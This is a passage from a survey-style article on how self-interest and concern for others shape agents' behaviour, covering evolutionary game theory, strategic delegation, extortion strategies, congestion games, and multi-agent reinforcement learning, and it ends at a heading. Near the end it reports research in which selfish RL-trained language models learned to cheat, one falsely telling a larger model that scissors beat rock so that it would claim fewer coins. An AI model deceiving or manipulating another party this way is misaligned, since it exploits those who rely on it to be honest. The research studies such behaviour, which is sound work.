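Altruists can also survive if they can recognise each other. Suppose every agent's type is visible and altruists cooperate only with altruists. (Such an agent no longer has a single w, since it gives weight to other altruists and none to pure optimisers.) An altruist gets 2 from altruists and 1 from pure optimisers, averaging 1 + x, while a pure optimiser gets 1 from everybody. The altruists' share therefore grows from any starting level, though slowly when they are rare. At a share of 1%, they average only 0.01 more than pure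 optimisers.

Mistakes change this result a lot. If altruists mistake a pure optimiser for an altruist with probability e, their lead becomes x(1 − e) − e, which is positive only when x is above e/(1 − e). With an error rate of 10%, altruists die out unless they already make up more than 11% of the population. Pure optimisers also have a reason to raise the error rate, because they earn 3 instead of 1 from each altruist they fool.

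### Hidden and visible preferences

Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, because agents act on their preferences while selection acts on their payoffs. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered it in 1992. Much of the later work assumed that agents know each other's preferences. Under that assumption, selection usually favours something other than pure self-interest, because a visible preference changes how other people behave. For example, Alger and Weibull (2012) note in *Homo Moralis* that someone proposing how to split a sum of money may offer more to a partner known to dislike unequal deals, so the partner gains from the dislike without having to act on it.

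A hidden preference can't influence anyone in this way. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if agents meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, selection leads to the Nash equilibria of the underlying payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

They also found that agents can upset such an equilibrium even if they rarely see a partner's preferences. Suppose agents see each other's types in only 1% of meetings, and altruists cooperate only when they recognise another altruist. In the other 99% they defect and earn as much as anyone else, so cooperating in the rare meetings puts them slightly ahead. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, qualified this finding by showing that if the signal carries almost no information about the partner, equilibria in which each player would strictly lose by switching remain stable,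 however often agents receive it. Occasional but reliable inspection of an agent's objective may therefore help cooperation more than constant, vague signals.

Alger and Weibull kept preferences hidden but dropped random matching. They allowed almost any preferences that a continuous function can describe, and one family stood out. Its members maximise

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the partner acted the same way

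where κ is the "degree of morality". An agent with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule and does what would be best if everyone did likewise. The main result is that selection favours a κ equal to r, the extra chance of meeting one's own type. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting adds 1 to the agent's own payoff but would take 1 away if both agents did it. An agent therefore cooperates when κ is above ½, and selection produces such agents when r is above ½, as in the calculation for altruists.

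Morality in this sense differs from altruism, although both lead to cooperation in the dilemma. Alger and Weibull illustrate the difference with a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested. In one version, two agents who both insist on going first get ½ each. If only one insists, it gets 2 and the one that yields gets 1. If both yield, they get nothing. In a population where everyone insists, a visiting pure optimiser yields, because 1 is better than ½, and its partner gets 2. An altruist would do the same. A visitor with κ = 1 follows the policy that would be best if both used it, which is to insist 60% of the time. Its partner then averages only 1.1.

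*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theory's main result and a way to repair it. It also argues that if agents can reach equilibria in which they randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Under both the original theory and this critique, selection can favour some concern for others when similar agents tend to interact with each other.

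Alger and Weibull expect selection to fit the degree of morality to each kind of interaction, so one person could be generous within the family and selfish in an anonymous market. This weakens one argument for building in a positive w, that it should carry over to new settings. A designer can make an agent that cares about strangers, but competition won't preserve that concern in a market where agents meet at random and can't see each other's objectives.

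### Giving an agent a goal its owner doesn't share

Owners can also choose an agent's visible objective for its effect on rivals. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example of the oil-rich desert, two countries gained by giving their representatives matching instructions that misstated the payoffs. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) showed that an owner can gain from distorting its agent's goal without any agreement with the rival. Economists call this strategic delegation. In the paper's model, two owners who care only about profit each hire a manager and set a bonus that depends on profit and sales revenue. The managers then compete, knowing each other's contracts.

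Suppose both firms make the same product at $40 a unit, each manager decides how much to make, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units. Two managers who maximise profit make 20 units each and earn their owners $400 each. Now one owner bases the bonus 70% on profit and 30% on sales revenue. Its manager raises output to 28, and the rival manager, facing a lower price, cuts back to 16. The owners' profits are:

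| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward profit only** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **Also reward sales** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses an objective to reward. Each gains by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, but both end up poorer when both do so. Under Fershtman and Judd's formula, 70–30 is the equilibrium bonus, so neither owner could do better by switching to a different mix while the other keeps it. At the resulting output of 24 units each, the bonus has the same effect as a weight of w = −½ on the rival's profit.

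When managers choose prices, the best distortion is reversed. Suppose the two products differ slightly, each unit costs $20 to make, and each firm sells 53 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If the managers maximise profit, they charge $31 and each firm earns $242. In equilibrium, the owners penalise sales, which has the same effect as w = ¼, so the managers charge $32 and each firm earns $252.

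An owner wants an aggressive manager when firms compete on quantity, because a rival makes less if the firm makes more, and a mild manager when they compete on price, because a rival responds to a higher price by raising its own. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) found the same pattern, with delegation moving quantity competition closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion. So when the agents set prices, a milder objective helps both owners at their customers' expense. Fershtman and Judd excluded bonuses tied directly to a rival's profit, partly because they thought such bonuses might be illegal as an aid to collusion.

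This depends on the rival knowing about the bonus, so each owner wants its own bonus to be public. The distortion also shrinks as the number of firms grows. If the owners could foresee demand, each could order its manager to make 20 units. A manager with fixed orders wouldn't respond to a rival's bonus, so the other owner would gain nothing by distorting its own manager's goal. Owners who delegate because they can't foresee conditions can't give such orders.

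### Reciprocity in repeated games

When agents meet repeatedly, selection can favour cooperation even if they are matched at random and cannot see each other's preferences. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat scores 9 against a player that always defects, which scores 12, but two tit-for-tat players score twice as much as two defectors. Tit-for-tat does better on average than constant defection once it makes up more than a ninth of the population. Selection acts only on behaviour here, so a successful tit-for-tat player may care about its partner or only about itself.

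The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested such strategies around 1980 by inviting game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 entries, won. Axelrod published the results and ran a second tournament with 62 entries. Their designers knew what had won the first tournament, but tit-for-tat won again.

Tit-for-tat can't finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won Axelrod's tournaments by scoring fairly well against almost every program, while aggressive programs lowered each other's scores. Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful programs multiplied. Some that exploited weak opponents did well at first, then declined as those opponents disappeared.

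A tournament result depends on who enters. Tit-for-tat also has a weakness that appears only when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting. Each averages a payoff of 1.5 per round instead of 2.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson claimed that a player of the repeated dilemma could "enforce a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards", in words that *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes. Their strategies look only at the previous round and cooperate with fixed probabilities. In the dilemma used here, a player could follow these:

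| Previous round | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the partner defected | 30% |
| Only this player defected | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Count cooperating as 100% and defecting as 0%, and look at how the player's chance of cooperating changes after each outcome. It falls by 20 points after mutual cooperation and by 70 after being the only cooperator, rises by 50 after being the only defector, and stays put after mutual defection. In every case, the change is one tenth of

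(own payoff − 1) − 3 × (partner's payoff − 1)

with 10 points counting as 0.1. The rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever, so over a long game these changes average zero, and so must the expression. The player's average gain over mutual defection is therefore three times its partner's, whatever the partner does. Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate.

| Partner's strategy | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
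|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.43 | 2.29 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| The same extortion | 1 | 1 |

A partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeats Press and Dyson's point that the partner's best reply is to cooperate every time, which gives the extortioner more than mutual cooperation would. A partner that learns only to maximise its own payoff is therefore an ideal victim. If it also gives positive weight w to the extortioner's payoff, cooperating becomes more attractive still. It would prefer mutual defection only if it were spiteful, with w below −⅓.

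Tit-for-tat resists extortion because it forces equal scores, and an extortioner allows equal scores only when both players get 1. Young (2017), in *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that it is also an efficient defence when the players take turns. A player who uses this defence gets 1 a round, less than the 1.43 they would get by yielding.

Extortion works less well in a population, because extortioners also meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortion can help cooperation get started but isn't the final outcome of selection. Among unconditional defectors, extortioners earn a payoff of 1 like everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once extortioners are common, cooperators can enter, because they earn 1.43 from an extortioner, compared with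 0 from a defector.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, identified strategies from the same mathematical family that forgive defection and still dominate evolving populations. A generous player bears the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, whereas an extortioner takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection. In the dilemma used here, one generous strategy is a version of tit-for-tat that forgives a defection one time in five. Against an unconditional defector, it averages 0.8 per round and the defector averages 1.4.

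Yet neither a defector nor the extortioner above can invade a population of these generous players. The generous players earn 2 from one another, while a defector earns 1.4 from them and the extortioner earns 1.6. Forgiveness also ends the cycles of retaliation that mistakes start. But it makes generosity harder to establish. In long games without mistakes, generous players must make up more than a quarter of the population to outperform unconditional defectors, while strict tit-for-tat players can do so with a tiny share.

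Stewart and Plotkin found that selection disproportionately favoured generous strategies, even when all strategies for the repeated game were available. Yet over a long game, a generous player never scores more than its partner, while an extortioner never scores less, so an owner who judges an agent by how often it beats its partner would pick the extortioner.

Experiments with people have given conflicting results. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory study by Christian Hilbe and colleagues in which people cooperated with extortioners only half as often as with generous players, so generosity earned more. In the 2015 experiment, extortion earned more. The paper's explanation is that the earlier subjects may have had too little time to learn that cooperating with an extortioner earned them more. If so, extortion should work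 best against patient partners that learn well and don't mind unfairness, a description that fits many software agents better than people.

### When altruism makes congestion worse

So far, altruism has left the altruist worse off but helped its partner. It can also leave everyone worse off, including when everyone is an altruist.

Suppose two agents each have a job to run on one of two servers. A server takes 10 minutes to run one job, or 20 minutes to run two at once. Each server holds one agent's data, and running a job on the other server adds 15 minutes to transfer the data. If each agent uses the server that holds its own data, both finish in 10 minutes. But suppose each has started on the server that holds the other's data, so both take 25 minutes.

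If one agent moves back to its own data while the other stays, its own time falls from 25 minutes to 20, but the extra load raises the other's time from 25 to 35. A pure optimiser moves anyway. The other agent then moves too, and both finish in 10 minutes. An agent with w above ½ stays where it is, because it gives the other's 10 extra minutes more weight than the 5 minutes it would save. Two such agents remain at 25 minutes out of consideration for each other. Each is right about the effect of moving alone, but both would finish in 10 minutes if they moved together.

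Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues studied congestion games of this kind, in which agents choose among shared resources and delays grow in a straight line with use. As *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) reports, they proved that if everyone has the same w between 0 and 1, the total delay in any equilibrium without randomising is at most

(5 + 4w) / (2 + w)

times the lowest possible total. That is 2.5 for pure optimisers and 3 for full altruists. The server example reaches 3 if the transfer takes 20 minutes, since two agents with w = 1 then have no reason to leave an outcome that costs them 30 minutes each instead of 10.

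These are worst cases. The good arrangement is also an equilibrium for altruists, and two agents that could talk could easily agree to swap. The problem also depends on each agent being large enough to affect the others. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) describes research on traffic with countless tiny players, in which more altruism brings the worst equilibrium closer to the best outcome.

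That result doesn't extend to mixtures of altruists and selfish agents. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied roads shared by altruistic traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, and selfish human commuters. He compared the worst possible congestion on these roads with the congestion if everyone were selfish. The potential harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the share approaches zero or one. For any share in between, altruists can add more to congestion than selfishness alone ever can.

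Brown's result covers networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, and it doesn't mean that altruistic cars usually slow traffic. Hill and Brown (2024) later studied the conditions that guarantee such cars will help, in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*. A city that gradually replaced its human drivers with altruistic cars would need to check those conditions, because it would pass through the half-and-half mixture on the way.

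## Reinforcement-learning agents trained with shared or social rewards

A reinforcement-learning agent has to find a strategy by trial and error while its partners are also learning, whereas a theorist can specify an agent's strategy directly. The learning agent's reward therefore affects what it manages to learn as well as what counts as success.

### How selfish learners come to defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates by choosing a single move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that real cooperation is a property of a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions over many steps. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a multi-step game in which the long-run payoffs of cooperative and defecting policies have the same structure as those of a one-move social dilemma.

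In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. Hits earn no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. The agents learned independently, each treating the other as part of its environment. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often if apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often if apples were plentiful. Each agent was trained only to maximise its own reward and learned to attack because doing so got it more apples, so aggressive behaviour does not show that an agent has a competitive objective.

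*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) studied the two games that many later studies have used. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, seeing only the area near them, and each apple again gives a reward of 1.

Cleanup is a public-good game. Apples grow in a field only if a player leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns no reward. Waste keeps building up, and each round starts with too much of it for any apples to grow.

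Harvest is a shared-resource game. At each step, a picked apple has a 5% chance of growing back if at least three others remain nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. Regrowth therefore takes 200 steps on average with one apple nearby, compared with 20 steps with three. An agent that takes the last apple in an area earns a reward of 1, but no more apples will grow there for anyone. In both games, an agent can reduce another's reward by 50, losing 1 itself.

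Selfish agents do badly in these games for two reasons. An agent that cleans or harvests with restraint gives up reward itself, while the benefit goes to everyone. The second reason is what machine-learning researchers call credit assignment: the consequences arrive long after the action, when four other agents have been acting too, so agents rarely learn by trial and error which actions caused them. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained selfish agents on versions of both games. The agents began with negative scores because they fined one another at random. They soon learned to stop fining, but never learned to clean or to harvest sustainably.

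### Paying every agent the team's total

The simplest remedy is to give each agent the sum of everyone's rewards, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N, which sets w to 1 for every agent. This removes the conflict of interest but makes credit assignment harder. In a group of five equal earners, four-fifths of an agent's reward comes from apples that others picked, perhaps out of its sight. An agent that stands still while the others work gets the same reward as they do, so it may learn to do nothing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Hughes and colleagues add that misleading rewards become a bigger problem as the group grows, that agents may have no access to one another's rewards, and that team-trained agents adapt too closely to their training partners.

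*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) tested a team reward with two agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where half of cleaning attempts fail. In each of ten training runs, one agent cleaned and the other did almost no cleaning. The pair collected 0.18 apples per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs, which also ended up with a single cleaner. The team-reward pairs cleaned nearly as much as the best pairs in the study but collected 42% fewer apples, so the shared goal had not led them to work efficiently.

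### Penalties for having less and for having more

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a different reward from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. Agent i maximises

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term penalises the agent for having less than others, and the β term for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. Because agents pick apples at different moments, the penalties compare running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

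With two agents, the formula gives the other's payoff a weight of −α/(1 + α) when the agent is behind and β/(1 − β) when it is ahead. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05, or weights of about −0.83 and 0.05. The term "inequity aversion" therefore covers both strong competition when behind and mild cooperation when ahead.

The guilt and envy penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, when groups of five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them came to clean regularly, and the group's total reward rose well above that of selfish agents. Envy did not help there, because fining agents did not teach them to clean. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples, because it fined agents that picked too many. Each fine took 51 apples' worth of reward from the two agents involved, so the group lost much of what it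 had gained by preserving the apples.

In a separate test, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in different rooms and gave one of them half as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer agent's unpicked apples. Selfish agents did not press it, but envious agents, which had the same penalty that protected the orchard in Harvest, spitefully pressed it even though they gained no apples by doing so.

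Part of the benefit came from better learning. Guilt penalises a free-rider while it is pulling ahead, long before the apples run out. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. A designer might therefore get some of the same effect from any timely signal of future damage, without giving the agent a concern for others.

The envious agent in Harvest did not lose out to its four selfish partners. Guilt succeeded in Cleanup only when guilty agents made up a large part of the group, and Hughes and colleagues conceded that these agents were "quite exploitable".

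### Aiming for a share

McKee and colleagues took their reward from research on social value orientation, the psychological study of how people like to divide gains between themselves and others. They describe a division by an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

If an agent earns 3 and the others average 1, θ is about 18°. Equal earnings give 45°, and an agent that earns nothing while the others earn something is at 90°. Each agent has a target angle and maximises

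u = own reward − k × |target − θ|

where k sets how much the target matters. Agents with a target of 90° count as altruists, and those with a target of 0° as selfish. Taken literally, though, the formula makes a 0° agent slightly competitive, since it loses reward whenever the others earn anything.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The equality score runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

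| Population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups made up entirely of altruistic agents earned high totals, but individual earnings were very unequal, which a designer who looked only at the total would miss. Each agent's target was for the others to have the apples, but some agents still had to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while the rest worked.

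McKee and colleagues conclude that variety helps, because the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in uniform ones. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed result may be due as much to that population's mean as to its variety. The two kinds of population shared only one mean, 45°. At that mean, mixing raised the total reward in Harvest by about 15%, though results differed widely between runs, and the total in Cleanup stayed close to zero.

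In the two mixed populations that the researchers examined closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more and left the last apple on a tree more often. They also earned less relative to their partners. An owner who compared earnings within the group would therefore have a reason to switch to a less altruistic agent, even though the group depended on the altruists.

All these agents played with varied partners, but only ones from the population they had trained in. A later paper on the same idea, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), says that the effect of mixed preferences on how agents handle new partners is still under-explored.

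### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues tried to prevent altruists from splitting into servants and beneficiaries. Their paper went online in July 2026 but carries the header of a 2022 conference, and its baselines are from that period. For two agents, the objective is

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where "own" and "other" are the rewards that each agent collects from the present step onwards, a is the share of weight on oneself, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and lower values of ρ penalise unequal results.

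The researchers chose a = 0.3, so before any adjustment for fairness, an agent values its partner's reward more than twice as much as its own. If the two agents have 10 apples to share, then at ρ = 1, giving all 10 to the partner scores 7 and an even split scores 5, so each agent would try to serve the other. At ρ = 0.2, the value used in Cleanup, giving all 10 away scores 1.7, while an even split still scores 5.

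| Reward | Runs in which both cleaned | Cleanup apples per step | Harvest apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Selfish | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

In the ordinary version of Cleanup, where cleaning never fails, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs. The Harvest comparison used a single random seed, so it is weaker evidence. In another Harvest test with groups of five, even a very strong preference for fairness didn't fully prevent overharvesting.

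Every agent in these comparisons played with a partner that had the same objective. The researchers note that their agents tend not to punish free-riders, which suggests that a selfish partner would do well against them, but the study did not test that pairing.

### Steering what a partner learns

Opponent shaping leaves the reward selfish and changes what the agent takes into account while it learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy settings θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating its partner's settings θ₂ as fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), the source of the LOLA method that Stastny and colleagues used in their bargaining games, replaces this with

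V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the next step the partner will take to improve its own payoff. That step depends on how agent 1 behaves, so agent 1 can influence it.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects, while the partner cooperates at some fixed rate. If agent 1 is an ordinary learner, cooperation only costs it 1 each time, so p and q both fall towards zero. A LOLA agent also takes into account how its partner's next learning update will change the partner's behaviour. Each time the partner cooperates, the partner loses 1 immediately and gains 2(p − q) in the next round, so it will learn to cooperate more if p exceeds q by more than ½. If the partner learns quickly enough, a LOLA agent in agent 1's position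 does best to raise p and lower q, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) reports that LOLA agents did learn tit-for-tat in this game.

LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner that isn't trying to shape other agents' learning. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents interact. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to steer the other without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several attempts to fix the method, including one that combines it with a more stable learning rule.

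The cost of LOLA's calculation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Advantage Alignment, a method from 2025, replaces the calculation with a simple correction. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average play. Leaving aside the discounting of distant rounds, the method reinforces agent 1's action in proportion to

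A₁ + β × (sum of agent 1's recent advantages) × A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the action's advantages for agent 1 and its partner. Suppose an action costs agent 1 one point and gives the partner two, and β is 0.5. If agent 1's recent advantages sum to 3, the expression is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat the kindness. If they sum to −3, it is −4, and agent 1 learns to withhold it. The agent acts as if it had a positive w after good treatment and a negative one after bad treatment, although its goal remains its own reward.

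### Language models that learn greed or reciprocity

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first trained open language models from several families on the prisoner's dilemma with ordinary selfish reinforcement learning. They labelled the moves A and B to disguise the game. The models initially cooperated some of the time, a habit from earlier training, but all of them gradually became greedy because greed earned a higher reward.

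Trust-and-Split is the most demanding of their three games. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each holds a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and a coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents send each other one message, then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their claims. Each agent averages 50 a round if all the coins go to whichever agent values them more, but only 27.5 if both always claim everything.

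The researchers compared three kinds of agent built on the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Defectors learned from their own reward, cooperators learned from the sum of both agents' rewards, and the third kind was trained with Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 | 27.5 |
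| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two agents trained with the shared reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Against a defector, they earned barely a third as much, which is less than defectors earn against each other. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperating with each other but lost little to defectors. The Advantage Alignment averages include two failed training runs out of eight, in which the agents became greedy.

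Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents, which is a harder test because the new agents can search for a weakness. The agents learned to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, but they learned to cheat when facing GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning effort. One trick they learned without being taught was to claim that scissors beat rock and that the larger model should therefore ask for fewer coins, which it did. A stronger model would probably reject that claim.

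The method needs access to the partner's rewards during training, but not afterwards. So far it has worked only on the Qwen-2.5 family. When the researchers tried Olmo 3 7B without retuning the settings, all three runs broke down into malformed text. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two richer games.

### Reciprocity without seeing the partner's reward

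Two firms that train agents separately are unlikely to share reward data. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, therefore have the agent estimate its partner's payoff by imagining itself in the partner's place. Let Q(x, y) be the long-run value to the agent of playing x while the other plays y. The agent chooses its move to maximise

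Q(own move, partner's move) + α × Q(partner's predicted move, own move)

The second term is what the agent would get if the two swapped roles. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, if the agent expects its partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 2 + 2α and defecting is worth 3. If it expects its partner to defect, cooperating is worth 3α and defecting is worth 1 + α. The agent cooperates in both cases if α is above ½, the same threshold as for w. The objective is therefore still cooperative even though the rewards are private, because the agent uses its own payoffs to estimate its partner's. This estimate makes sense only if both sides have the same moves and roughly the same incentives, so it would be hard to apply to a buyer and a seller.

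These agents reached the best joint result in the prisoner's dilemma and two other simple games when they played against copies of themselves. This held even when the two players' payoffs differed in size, as long as the outcomes kept the same order.

The researchers then paired the agent with a selfish learner trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. In their version of the dilemma, each player scores 3 if both cooperate, and a player who exploits a cooperator scores 4. The cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the selfish learner 3.7.

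To prevent this, Morri and colleagues trained a second, hostile policy by changing the plus sign in the formula to a minus. The agent starts by cooperating and tallies how much less it gets from its partner's moves than a cooperative partner would have given it. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent is hostile for a set number of steps and then cooperates again. With this switch, the two players' combined payoff rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners. The method worked both when the agent was already trained and when it was still learning alongside its partner.

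In a small two-player version of Cleanup, the switch was less useful. The combined reward was 14 for two selfish learners, 18 when one agent was always cooperative, and 16 when that agent could switch, with run-to-run variation of up to 5. The switching agent tried to zap its partner more than five times as often as agents did when playing their own kind, and a zapped partner can't clean. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation helps less when agents need to coordinate work than when they need to prevent exploitation. Their method also works only with two players, because the agent has to know whom to punish.

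### Incentives between peers when rewards change

Methods with fixed penalties or bonuses can fail when the size of the underlying rewards changes. In MATE, an earlier method, agents acknowledge one another's cooperation with a token worth a set amount. With a token worth 1, mutual cooperation in the dilemma used earlier pays 4 and exploiting a cooperator pays 2. If the original payoffs grow tenfold but the token is still worth 1, mutual cooperation pays 22 and exploitation pays 29, so an agent again gains more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating.

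*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes DRIVE, a method in which the incentive grows and shrinks with the rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that figure. For training, the first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the reply it sent from its own reward.

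If a defector repeatedly earns 3 from a cooperator that earns 0, the reply is −3. The defector then learns from a reward of 0 and the cooperator from a reward of 3. Each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change that.

The researchers ran each method 20 times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four players, and in Harvest with twelve. While rewards stayed fixed, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative in the two larger games, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. When the researchers made rewards grow, decay or jump during training, DRIVE's performance hardly changed, while MATE's usually got worse and sometimes fell below that of selfish learning. Inequity aversion, with Hughes and colleagues' coefficients, did no better than selfish learning in either Coin Game. Those coefficients are also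 too small to deter exploitation in the prisoner's dilemma, where β = 0.05 reduces the payoff from exploiting a cooperator only from 3 to 2.85, still above the 2 from mutual cooperation.

All the DRIVE agents in these tests followed the protocol. Altmann and colleagues analyse cheating only in theory, and accept that an agent sending false replies could impose unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. A more basic problem between competing firms is that the penalty affects a defector only if its owner has agreed to subtract it during training, and an owner who profits from defection has little reason to agree.

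### What a high group reward shows

A high group reward in training shows that the agents found a good way to play with the partners they trained with. To find out whether this success carries over to new partners, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) proposed testing trained agents in a familiar game with a "background population" of unfamiliar agents, without letting the trained agents learn during the test. Neither Wei and colleagues' agents nor the DRIVE agents faced such a test in the experiments described here. The agents trained by Piche and colleagues and by Morri and colleagues did face selfish partners, and in both studies the unconditionally cooperative agents lost heavily.

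The Trust-and-Split results indicate how much this could matter in a market. Suppose those averages held in a large population of defectors and one other type of agent, meeting at random. If the others are cooperators trained on the summed reward, defectors earn more however common they are. Their lead is only 0.7 when they are rare, but it rises to 10 as they approach the whole population. If the others are Advantage Alignment agents, defectors earn less until they make up about 90% of the population. The cooperators earn a higher group reward among their own kind than Advantage Alignment agents do, at 49.9 against 41.6, but owners would gradually replace them.

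## Language models in public-goods and resource games

The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent writes down its reward, so anyone can check whether the reward gives weight to other parties. An LLM agent that plays a game from a written prompt has no such formula. Its objective depends on its training and on any role or goal the prompt gives it.

Developers train chat models to be considerate towards users, and some of this consideration carries over into games. Piche and colleagues' models initially cooperated some of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, but became greedy when they learned from their own reward. A role such as "fisherman" also influences a model's behaviour, through expectations about how such a person behaves. A stated goal can override the effects of both training and role, though not reliably.

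The same generous move can therefore mean different things, depending on the goal in the prompt. Suppose an agent contributes to a common pot in a game played once, where contributing always lowers its own payoff. If it was told to maximise its own points, it has made a mistake or ignored the instruction. If it was given no goal, the contribution is evidence of tendencies it acquired in training. In a repeated game, even an agent with a selfish goal may take less from a shared resource because that earns it more in the end. Results from studies that set a selfish goal shouldn't be pooled with results from studies that set none, because the first mostly measure skill at cooperating for one's own benefit, while the second come closer to measuring w.

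### The fishery

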